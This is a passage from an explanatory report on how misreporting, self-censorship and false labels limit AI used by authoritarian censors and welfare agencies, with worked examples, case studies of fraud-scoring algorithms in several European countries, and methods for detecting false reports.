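Yang tested the effects of censorship, and his data didn't include people answering questions about sleep or trying to avoid a visit. His study therefore can't show how much accuracy a city's welfare monitoring would lose to misreporting.

A censor with too few examples can still label them correctly, because anyone who knows the context can read a post and decide whether it criticizes the government. The censor can also pay people to write more examples. Ruta's city has plenty of examples, but some of their labels are false. Paying for more examples wouldn't fix those labels, because the city doesn't know which ones are false.

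The city is better off in another respect, because Ruta's lost job and unpaid bills are on file whatever she says on the phone, whereas a post that nobody writes leaves no trace on Weibo. A model trained on honest labels could still make good use of those facts.

Yang's remedy of training on speech from freer places suggests a way for the city to get accurate labels. It could borrow records from a neighbouring city where visits are voluntary and people have less reason to hide. A model trained on those records might learn that someone who lives alone, has lost a job and has stopped paying bills is often in distress. But the borrowed records would correct only the labels. If the model also used the phone answers as features, Ruta's false claim to be sleeping well would still lower her score.

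Foreign posts also help only if the same facts mean the same thing in China and abroad. Farrell notes that uncensored conversation abroad differs from what people in China would say if they could speak freely. Law adds that the coded language of Weibo and WeChat may look nothing like posts on X. In Law's simulations, foreign data did not fully make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's finding, because foreign posts can improve a censor's accuracy without making it good.

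### Harari's argument and the reply

Many people have expected AI to help dictators because dictators can collect more data. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, published in *The Atlantic*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing information. A democracy spreads the work among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates information and power in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. Because machine learning works better with more data, he argues, centralising information could become a decisive advantage for dictatorships.

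Harari doesn't think this is inevitable. He told National Geographic that history is like a pendulum, sometimes favouring distributed systems and sometimes centralised ones.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* with *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), which contends that AI distorts dictators' decisions and makes these rulers more dangerous. They write that AI can undermine such regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized*). They argue that officials falsify whatever figures affect their careers, as Soviet managers and Chinese grain officials did, and that a model trained on those figures reproduces the falsehoods. The model can also make the falsehoods worse, because the government acts on its output and then collects new data in the places where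 it acted.

Such a loop could start with groups A and B if the city trusts its model and sends its staff to B. Suppose the staff discover half of the distress that people there had been hiding. The recorded rate in B rises from 8 to 9 percent, while the rate in A stays at 5. The new records seem to confirm that the city was right to choose B, and the next model will favour B more strongly.

Farrell and his co-authors argue that these loops are likely to be worse under authoritarian rule, where fewer people can point out a mistake in public. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims and welcomed Yang's work as a proper test of a similar idea. Yang's study is only a partial test, however, because it concerns citizens who censor themselves and doesn't show that officials' false figures cause AI to mislead their leaders.

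The two sides are partly talking about different data. One of Harari's main examples is a government that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records. People can't misreport their DNA in a blood sample, so a billion samples are more useful than a million. Farrell and his co-authors mean data that people can shape to suit themselves. Harari is probably right about the value of size for a genetic database, and his critics are probably right about it for a survey of loyalty. Medical records fall in between, since they include both blood tests and whatever the patient chose to tell the doctor.

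Harari also imagines that North Korea might one day get around lying by making people wear bracelets that measure blood pressure and brain activity, and punishing anyone whose body shows anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un. These signals are hard to fake, but to interpret them the government would need labelled examples of people who were angry at Kim and people who were only afraid of the bracelet, and few North Koreans would admit to being angry. The headbands on the pupils in Guangping have the same problem if the model is trained to recognise distress from the pupils' own answers.

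### Why cameras may escape the problem

Some surveillance AI seems to have strengthened the Chinese state. Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues gathered data on China's facial-recognition companies and their government contracts. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* quotes him as saying that unrest in a region leads local agencies, such as police departments, to buy more facial-recognition AI. His co-author, the Harvard economist David Yang, said in a talk titled *AI-tocracy* that this investment suppresses later unrest. The team also found that the state's spending leads the companies that sell the technology to innovate further.

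Facial recognition avoids the problem of self-censored data because it matches faces to names, and the state can check those matches against the photographs on its identity cards. Those labels don't depend on what anybody is willing to say. A face is also hard to change, so a person who stays silent at a protest can still be identified. The software can learn to recognise faces from anybody's photographs. The political scientist Rory Truex wondered in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* whether China might have too few dissidents to train facial recognition to catch them, but such a shortage would matter only if the police wanted to predict who will become a dissident.

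Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that AI is good at identifying known individuals in controlled settings and at filtering content that follows predictable patterns, but they say it is much less reliable at searching millions of ordinary people for those who might be dangerous. They mention Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow underground's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The police already knew what he had done and only needed his name.

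People can hide from cameras with some effort. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers, and some Russian activists painted their faces to confuse facial recognition software. Cameras are also less useful when huge crowds protest at once. Iran installed AI-driven street cameras after the 2022 protests to catch women who broke the dress code, yet in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, not technology.

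Beraja and Eddie Yang can both be right. If cameras deter people from protesting, the government faces fewer protests but also learns less about what people want. Beraja measures success by the reduction in protests, which a government can achieve while knowing very little about public opinion. A welfare agency needs more than records that show few problems, because its job is to find people who need help.

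A camera would be of limited use to such an agency anyway. One in the entrance to Ruta's building could show that she hasn't gone out for nine days. That is more reliable evidence than her answer on the phone, but she might be depressed, have flu or be working from home. The city would still need honest labels to learn how often nine days indoors means distress.

### What an automated censor does well

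A model can be inaccurate on individual cases and still be useful. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, which shares its title with the facial-recognition research, studied an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They compared its decisions with those of human censors, tested how well it handled disguised keywords, and examined how it treated calls for collective action and other political threats.

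Cao and colleagues found a notable gap between the system's decisions and those of human censors. This is consistent with Yang's argument but doesn't confirm it, because the system and the censors can disagree for many reasons, including the censors' own inconsistency. They conclude that the system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a scale that people can't match, rather than imitating human censors perfectly. These abilities support China's other methods of control.

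In practice, people and software divide the work. Law describes AI making the first pass and human reviewers deciding the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents about the surveillance technology China exports show a similar arrangement, in which analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

A welfare agency could use a mediocre model in the same way, to decide which files a caseworker reads first. The caseworker can correct a false alarm after reading the file, but she may never open the file of someone whom false labels have pushed to the bottom of the pile. Human review therefore helps the people a model wrongly flags more than those it misses, and in Ruta's city the second group is the larger worry.

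### Thresholds and rare threats

Every system of this kind needs a threshold, and Anastasopoulos and Lian call choosing it "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A government that sets the threshold low catches more opponents but also harasses more innocent people, who may turn against it, while one that sets it high misses real opponents.

The dilemma is severe because dissidents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. The table compares this with Ruta's city, where 500 of 10,000 residents are in serious distress, assuming an equally accurate model.

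| | Threats | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Real cases | 10 | 500 |
| Real cases flagged | about 10 | 495 |
| People flagged by mistake | about 10,000 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.1% | 84% |

In the first column, the police have to look through about a thousand innocent people for every real threat. In the second column, five out of six flags are correct. False alarms are only a mild problem when detecting distress because distress is common, but they would be a larger problem for something as rare as a suicide in the next 30 days, which REACH VET tries to predict.

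Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. That is true only if accuracy stays the same. A system that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag about 100 innocent people in a million instead of 10,000. Their case that better AI won't solve the problem therefore depends on their other two reasons: people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials and suppliers distort the data. Both limit how accurate a system can become, however much computing power it has.

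Moving the threshold also can't correct a ranking that hiding has reversed. With a threshold of 8 percent, the hypothetical city would visit only group B. To include group A, it would have to lower the threshold to 5 percent, and it would then visit everyone in both groups.

Their main case study is China's health code, a phone app that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine someone to their home, which makes the app the closest system in this debate to Ruta's compulsory visit. Many people received red codes without an explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Public anger grew, protests spread that November, and the government abruptly relaxed its rules on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such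 cycles of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

The health code is weaker evidence about prediction than they suggest. Officials in Henan seem to have misused their control over the codes, which they could have done even if the model were perfectly accurate. The government also had economic reasons to give up its covid policy, whatever errors the app made. The episode is better evidence about trust, because someone who has seen an official turn a health code red for political reasons has good grounds to lie to the next health app.

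People who believe that AI sees everything may censor themselves even when no one is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. The government gains obedience but gets worse data. If a city advertised its phone service as an AI that could detect distress in people's voices, for example, more residents might be too afraid to pick up, even if the software had no such ability.

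### Do large language models change the result?

Yang had described his main results by 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. A large language model learns from text from many countries before anyone gives it a particular task, so a Chinese censor who uses one may already have much of the foreign data that helped in Yang's experiment.

Censors have begun to use such models. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship and improve surveillance. The news site TechCrunch examined a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model to assess. Its targets included political satire, such as historical stories used to make a point about current leaders. An older filter that matched forbidden words would probably have missed many of these stories. A model trained on the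 history has a fair chance of detecting the point, even if nobody in China has told that story before.

There is also reason to think the problem persists, since much of the Chinese text that models learn from comes from places where the government controls what people can write. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, against 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. When Yang asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it gave more praise in Chinese than in English. So at least in 2024, what the model had learned in one language didn't fully carry over to another.

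An earlier experiment shows how the choice of text can have this effect. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on each of the two encyclopedias. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The two sets of embeddings linked very different adjectives to ideas such as democracy and freedom, and to people and events in Chinese history. They also found that this difference could affect other software built on the embeddings. Yang and Roberts later argued that democracies also influence AI in authoritarian states, because their data are valuable to the AI those states use for repression.

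China also requires the models on its domestic market to censor their own answers, which could make them worse censors, since a model that can't discuss a subject would be bad at judging what people say about it. Margaret Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, had refused to answer some of her questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was using it to plan a relative's visit to the Great Wall when Mao came up, and the whole chat disappeared. Pan explained that this kind of deletion happens in the app, on top of the model. A state agency that ran the model on its own computers could presumably leave that layer out.

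More recent evidence doesn't settle the matter. In 2025, Cao and colleagues found that a commercial system still differed from human censors. The leaked examples show what someone wanted a language model to catch, not how often it succeeded. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, includes experiments on open-source language models, and he concludes that authoritarian politics both enhance and constrain what AI can do for repression. Language models have probably weakened his original result more for plain criticism, which people abroad write in great quantities, than for new slang and wordless protests.

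When people hide distress, a language model's broad training data helps in a different way. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what happens to people who lose their jobs and stop opening their post, including accounts by people who had no reason to hide their troubles from Ruta's city. Although it can't recover a fact that Ruta leaves out when she says "I'm sleeping well", it could estimate her risk better than a model trained only on the city's false labels.

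The city might still reject it. Suppose a general language model puts the risk of distress in group A at the true rate of 20 percent, while a model trained on the city's records puts it at 5 percent. The city compares them by their average squared error, where lower is better:

| Estimate for group A | Error against the city's records | Error against people's real condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (general language model) | 0.070 | 0.160 |
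| 5% (trained on the city's records) | 0.048 | 0.183 |

The city can calculate only the middle column, so it would choose the model that is wrong. If the city trained the language model further on local records, the estimate would move from 20 percent towards 5, and the test results would improve with each round.

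## Detecting false reports

Ruta's city would choose its models better if it could tell which of its records were false. An analyst can look for patterns that are rare in honest data, compare reports with a measurement the reporter doesn't control, or investigate a random sample. In this section, "welfare" mostly means public benefits, because agencies have built most of their detectors to catch people who claim too much. It means well-being when the subject is hidden distress.

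### Bunching and improbable digits

Colombia's poverty scores piled up just below the cut-off for health insurance. To measure such bunching, an analyst fits a smooth curve to the number of cases at values well away from the cut-off, extends the curve across it, and measures how far the reported numbers differ from the curve. For example, suppose a day counts as clean if a city's pollution index is 100 or less. The curve predicts 50 days a year between 96 and 100 and another 50 between 101 and 105, but the city reports 65 and 35. Officials have probably moved about 15 days across the cut-off.

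Chinese cities reported their own "Blue Sky" days until about 2012, and Ghanem and Zhang found that the reports bunched at the cut-off (Lin Yang, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, 2026). Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone lied, because a city could have stopped a factory for an afternoon on a borderline day. Similarly, a benefits claimant can actually work fewer hours to stay under an income limit.

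Digit tests look for invented numbers. In many collections of figures that range from tens to millions, such as town populations, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many sets of reported amounts, about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. People who make figures up tend to spread the first digits more evenly. Last digits should usually be equally common, so each should appear about 100 times among 1,000 amounts, and chance will rarely move a digit's count more than 30 away from that. If 160 of the amounts end in 7, somebody should check the forms they came from.

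Honest data can fail both the Benford's law test and the last-digit test. The incomes of benefit claimants fall in too narrow a range to follow Benford's law, and many people round their rent to the nearest hundred. A false report can also pass the last-digit test, because subtracting 200 from a true income leaves the last digit unchanged.

Neither method would expose Ruta, who simply denied having any problem. Her answer about sleep contains no digits, and she would add to a bunch only if she knew the threshold and aimed just below it.

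### Night lights and growth figures

Satellites record how brightly each country shines at night, and countries generally get brighter as their economies grow. For countries with poor national accounts, *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil) recommends giving roughly equal weight to the official growth figure and the growth predicted from lights. If the government reports 6 percent and the lights predict 2, the best estimate is about 4. This makes sense when the errors in both figures are unintentional, but if the government inflated its figure on purpose, half of the exaggeration remains in the average.

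In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used satellite data on night-time lights to detect exaggerated GDP growth. He compared how much reported GDP rises across countries for the same increase in light. It rises more in autocracies, even after he accounts for many other differences between countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 3 percent would be reported as a little over 4 percent.

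Martinez also found that the gap widens when a government has more reason to exaggerate or faces weaker constraints. Autocracies might grow in ways that need less light, but a difference in industry would not obviously explain this pattern. Governments would also find the lights very hard to fake, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of his paper.

Because the overstatement compounds, 20 years of 3 percent growth reported as 4.05 percent would make the official economy about 22 percent larger than the real one. Nove's law of equal cheating would fail for such a government, because the padding would have to grow every year as a share of output.

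Democracies may not be a reliable baseline either. Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies and found that overstated growth tends to precede a rise in support for the government. An overstatement of about 1 percent was associated with a 0.5 percent increase in voting intentions for the incumbent. If democracies also overstate growth, comparing autocracies with them will make the autocracies look more honest than they are.

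### Pollution readings before and after automation

Night-time lights are only loosely related to GDP. China's air-pollution reforms allowed a more direct comparison, because automatic monitors measured the same pollution that local officials had been reporting. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings from just before and after the day each station became automatic. There is no reason for traffic, factories or weather to change on that day, so a sudden jump should come from the reporting.

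After monitoring was automated, reported levels of PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. The old figures had therefore left out about a quarter of the pollution. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities and estimated an increase in more than 70 percent of the cities, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). The increase was statistically significant on its own in 33 cities, so the problem was not confined to a few dishonest offices.

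An earlier working paper by Greenstone and colleagues reports that underreporting was worse in poorer cities. New instruments might read higher than old ones for innocent reasons, but that would not easily explain this pattern. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters once the readings rose, so the false figures had probably done some harm.

Some officials tampered with air monitors. In 2018, people in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, blocked the monitors' air inlets, sprayed water on sensors, aimed electric fans at the sampling ports and switched equipment off at night. Lin Yang estimates that this lowered the readings by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the private firm that maintained the monitors.

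In late 2016, China's central government tried to prevent tampering by taking about 1,500 air-monitoring stations away from local governments and hiring six companies to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye, in a study discussed by Lin Yang, found that local governments then steered other contracts to whichever company ran their station. After a city signed such a contract, its ground pollution readings fell while satellite measures stayed the same. The researchers calculate that this undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in those cities.

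Lin Yang is not fully convinced by the study. The satellite data average pollution over squares 10 kilometres wide, so moving a dirty workshop a few kilometres from the monitor would look the same as tampering. A city might also hire a company because the company already works there. Even if the study is right, officials who could once change readings without giving anything in return now had to award a contract to get them changed.

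### Why auditors need a random sample

An audit can establish whether a single file is accurate, but what an agency learns about everyone else depends on which files it audits. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 benefit recipients, and 2 percent of each group misreport. Staff suspect group A, so they audit 900 people there and 100 in group B. On average, they find 18 cases in A and 2 in B.

If the agency labels everyone it has not audited as honest, its records will show nine times as much misreporting in A. A model trained on those records will reproduce the agency's suspicion of A, and the agency will send even more auditors there. This starts the kind of feedback loop that Farrell and his co-authors describe.

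Training a model only on audited files avoids that mistake, but staff usually pick files to audit because something looks wrong. The audited files therefore differ from the rest, and the model learns nothing about kinds of misreporting that nobody thought to investigate. An ethics committee at Cnaf, France's family-benefits agency, raised this concern in *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). Members wanted the agency to consider people who might escape checks altogether because their scores are low, as well as those it checks too often.

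A random sample gives every recipient the same chance of an audit. If auditors check 1,000 people at random and find 20 who misreported, the true rate is probably between 1 and 3 percent. The agency can also see how many of the 20 its model would have missed, which it can't learn by auditing only the cases the model flags.

Random audits find few cases for the effort, and most of the people they inconvenience have done nothing wrong. In *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), a Cnaf working group described random selection as the only alternative to using people's economic situation, and as equivalent to giving up targeting. An agency could combine the two, however, by using a small random sample to check its targeted audits.

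### One correct flag in four

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 people, of whom 2 percent misreport. Its detector catches 80 percent of the misreporters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest people.

| | Misreporting | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are correct, because honest people outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1. The detector still does far better than chance, since 6,500 random audits would find only about 130 false reports. But a caseworker who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about three times out of four. Half of the flags would be correct if the detector wrongly flagged only 1.6 percent of honest people.

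The result also depends on what counts as a case. At Cnaf, about 18 percent of all files contain a long-running overpayment, and at that rate nearly four out of five of the same detector's flags would be correct. But many overpayments are mistakes. Gilman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, defines welfare fraud as intentional misrepresentation or omission and argues that before the pandemic most so-called fraud was honest error or theft by others, such as agency caseworkers. A model trained on overpayments may therefore become good at finding people with complicated lives rather than people who commit fraud.

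### The Dutch childcare scandal and Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles to detect childcare benefit fraud. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Wrongful accusations can also corrupt later models, because a model trained with those accusations as fraud labels would learn to flag similar parents.

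Amsterdam designed a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. More than half of the investigations caseworkers had started found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would check each application the model flagged, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

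The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that over half of these cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Here is how the first version treated two groups of applicants:

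| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Blameless foreign applicants were much more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. When the real rate of errors differs between groups, reducing one of these gaps will widen another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden.

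These figures imply that about half of the Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation. If only 7 in 100 had deserved it and the model's error rates had stayed the same, about 11 percent of its flags on Dutch applicants would have been correct, compared with 60 percent in the table. The city could therefore learn little from the training data about how the model would perform on ordinary applications.

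To reduce the bias against migrants, the data scientists gave less weight to past cases of serious errors by non-Western applicants and more weight to those by Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the bias, and the model seemed 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city then tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess flags but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the bias could be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a 22 percent gap would be only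 26 people. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the start. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still treat migrant women unfairly. But the city's own test had found that caseworkers were biased too, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on them.

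### Sweden, France and Britain

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning in 2013 to score people for benefit-fraud checks, including parents who claimed pay for days at home with a sick child. A high score automatically led to an investigation. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that journalists found in 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees at disproportionate rates, and was poor at identifying men and rich people who had cheated. The agency replied that its system was legal and that everyone entitled to a benefit would get it, flagged or not. It refused to reveal some details of the system because people could use them to avoid detection.

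The Swedish data-protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the agency withdrew the model that summer and that IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model to check it against the EU's new AI rules, and that it had no plans to bring it back because employers now send the agency data on absences. An employer's record can contradict a claim about a specific day, so the agency no longer needs to guess which kinds of parent are likely to lie.

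Since January 2026, France's Cnaf has used a new version of its model to look for overpayments of more than €600 over six months. The agency left out nationality, gender and address, and published the code and the weight of each variable. In 2024, data mining prompted 6.5 percent of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out. In *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency argues that the model matters less than critics suppose because data mining prompted under 1 percent of all 31.5 million checks that year, but most of those were automatic comparisons of records.

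Single parents account for 27 percent of the large, long-running overpayments, but they made up 49 percent of the top 1 percent of scores under the 2018 model. Staff check nearly all of those files. Cnaf expects single parents' share to be around 40 to 43 percent if it checks the top 5 percent. A group with a higher average risk becomes increasingly overrepresented towards the top of a ranking, so an agency that checks only the very top concentrates the burden on that group. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) describes a legal challenge before France's highest administrative court and cites an internal 2025 study in which Cnaf acknowledged discriminatory effects.

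Cnaf also fills in many people's income using outside data, which households can correct. Households that lower the figures by €150 or more in at least two quarterly returns are 2.9 times as likely to be in the group the model looks for. Cnaf says that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. But the outside data sometimes arrive late, and a person who honestly fixes a mistake will also raise their score.

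In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to screen requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million (Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026)). The department says that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that a person always makes the final decision. It also found that the model was more likely to refer foreign nationals, although staff rejected the same share of referrals for foreign and British applicants. Equal rejection rates don't show how many honest foreign applicants had to wait for a review. The department plans to retrain the model, partly because it referred people over 35 more often but was less often right about them. A body that monitors EU citizens'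 rights in Britain reviewed the nationality concerns and closed the review in August 2026 with no further action (IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)).

### Why hidden distress creates no contradiction

A Swedish parent who falsely claims to have stayed at home can be caught because her employer also has a record of that day. Ruta's file contains no second record of how she sleeps. Her lost job and unpaid bills make distress more likely, but they don't contradict her answer, since many people in the same situation are coping.

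The city could distrust anyone with her features who claims to be fine. If, as before, 40 in every 100 such people are in serious distress and half of the 40 hide it, 80 people will say that they are fine and 20 of them will be lying. If staff visited all 80, they would be right one time in four, about as often as the fraud detector. They would also force a visit on 60 people who had told the truth. Once residents like these learned about the visits, they would have little reason to answer honestly, or to answer at all. Even this plan requires the city to know that 40 of the 100 are in distress, but according to its own labels only 20 are.

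Linking more databases would expose Ruta only if she had told someone else the truth, such as a doctor. Frankel and Kartik's theory predicts that patients who knew of the link would start to mislead their doctors too. This is a realistic worry even in fraud detection. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes one major European city's welfare-fraud score, which used people's mental health history.

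Random audits have the same problem. An auditor can compare a claimed income with a bank statement, but to find out whether Ruta sleeps, they mostly have to ask her. If she thinks her answer could put her in hospital, she will probably give the same one again.

### Phone records and sensors as a check

Passive data, which a phone or sensor collects without asking people questions, might get around this. This report's best evidence on its accuracy concerns poverty. In the Afghan aid programme, Aiken and colleagues compared a model based on phone records with two survey measures, using 535 households whose records they could match. The AUC in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor. Random guessing would score 0.50.

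| Method | AUC | Selected households that were ultra-poor |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 0.68 | 42% |
| Consumption | 0.71 | 45% |
| Possessions | 0.73 | 49% |
| All three combined | 0.78 | – |

Choosing at random would have been right 27 percent of the time. Phone records were nearly as good as a survey, though more than half of the households they identified as ultra-poor were not. The combined method did best because the separate methods made different mistakes. A city could likewise combine phone data with other sources, but at this level of accuracy the data could not show that a particular person was lying.

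Phone records may also contain information about distress, but the evidence is slight. Households that the phone model wrongly selected tended to score worse on food security and psychological well-being than those it correctly passed over. But the survey measured the well-being of the main woman in the household, while the phone usually belonged to a man, and poverty could account for both results. A model of distress would still need to be trained on honest labels.

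People can also adapt to passive data collection. Small rewards led the Kenyan app users to change how they called and texted, and the officials in Linfen blew air at a pollution sensor. Aiken and colleagues suggest that a complex model may be harder to manipulate because people can't see how it works, but they acknowledge that this also makes its decisions harder to challenge.

The simplest adaptation is to have no phone or claim not to. About 16 percent of households in the Afghan villages had none. When Aiken and colleagues put those households first in line for aid, the phone method kept its AUC of 0.68, but when they put them last, it was only slightly better than choosing at random. Putting them first would give people who want aid a reason to hide a phone. Ruta's city would face a similar choice about residents whose phones send no data. Visiting them would disturb people who have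 lost a phone or can't afford one, but if the city doesn't visit them, Ruta can avoid a visit by switching her phone off.

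## Making honest reporting safe

Ruta would have no reason to switch off her phone if an honest answer could never bring an unwanted visitor to her door. Her city could disguise her answer so that no official can read it, or promise not to act on it. It could also make the visit less frightening, pay her to answer honestly, or ask more persuasively. In this section, "welfare" means well-being when we discuss distress and public benefits when we discuss fraud.

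### Randomised response

Suppose the city asks every resident, "Are you in serious distress?" Each resident first tosses a coin that nobody else can see. On tails, she tells the truth. On heads, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. Random answers alone then produce 25 percent yes, and if π is the true rate of distress,

share saying yes = 0.25 + 0.5π

If 30 percent say yes, the extra 5 points must come from the half who told the truth, so the true rate is 10 percent. Here is how 1,000 residents would answer on average:

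| | In distress | Not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100 | 900 |
| Say yes | 75 | 225 |
| Say no | 25 | 675 |

Three-quarters of the people who say yes are fine, so Ruta could say yes and still plausibly deny that she is in distress.

Computer scientists call this kind of protection local differential privacy. A procedure provides it at level ε if no answer is more than e^ε times as likely under one true condition as under another. Here a distressed resident says yes with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, as *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) shows. "Local" means that each answer is randomized before the city receives it, so the city never has a record of anyone's true condition. Google's Chrome browser has used a tool based on the same idea to detect security problems, according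 to *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018).

The protection wears off if the city keeps asking. Suppose it calls every month, residents toss new coins each time, and Ruta's condition doesn't change. If she says yes nine times out of twelve, the odds that she is in distress are 729 times what they were, and an official who first put the chance at 10 percent should now put it at about 99 percent.

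Randomised response also needs a much larger sample. With 1,000 residents, the estimate of 10 percent has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, compared with about 2 points for honest direct answers. To get the same precision, the city would have to ask about nine times as many people.

The method's biggest limitation is that it measures a population but cannot identify who needs help. If the city visited all 300 people who said yes, it would disturb 225 who were fine and miss 25 others who needed help. Residents would also learn that a yes brings a visit, and Ruta would face her original problem again.

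The answers can still improve a model. An analyst who knows the odds of the coin flips can estimate how the hidden trait varies with age, income or any other feature. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues point out in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* that many people wrongly think the method can produce only an overall percentage. If 40 percent of people who live alone, have just lost a job and have unpaid bills are in distress, 45 percent of them will say yes, and a model can recover the 40 percent from those answers. The city's labels showed only 20 percent because half of those in distress hid it.

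If the city then used this better model to decide whom to force visits on, honest answers from people like Ruta would lead it to visit people like her. One answer among thousands would hardly change the model, so each resident would have little to gain by lying. But a tenants' group could still urge everybody to say no.

### A test on people who had already been caught

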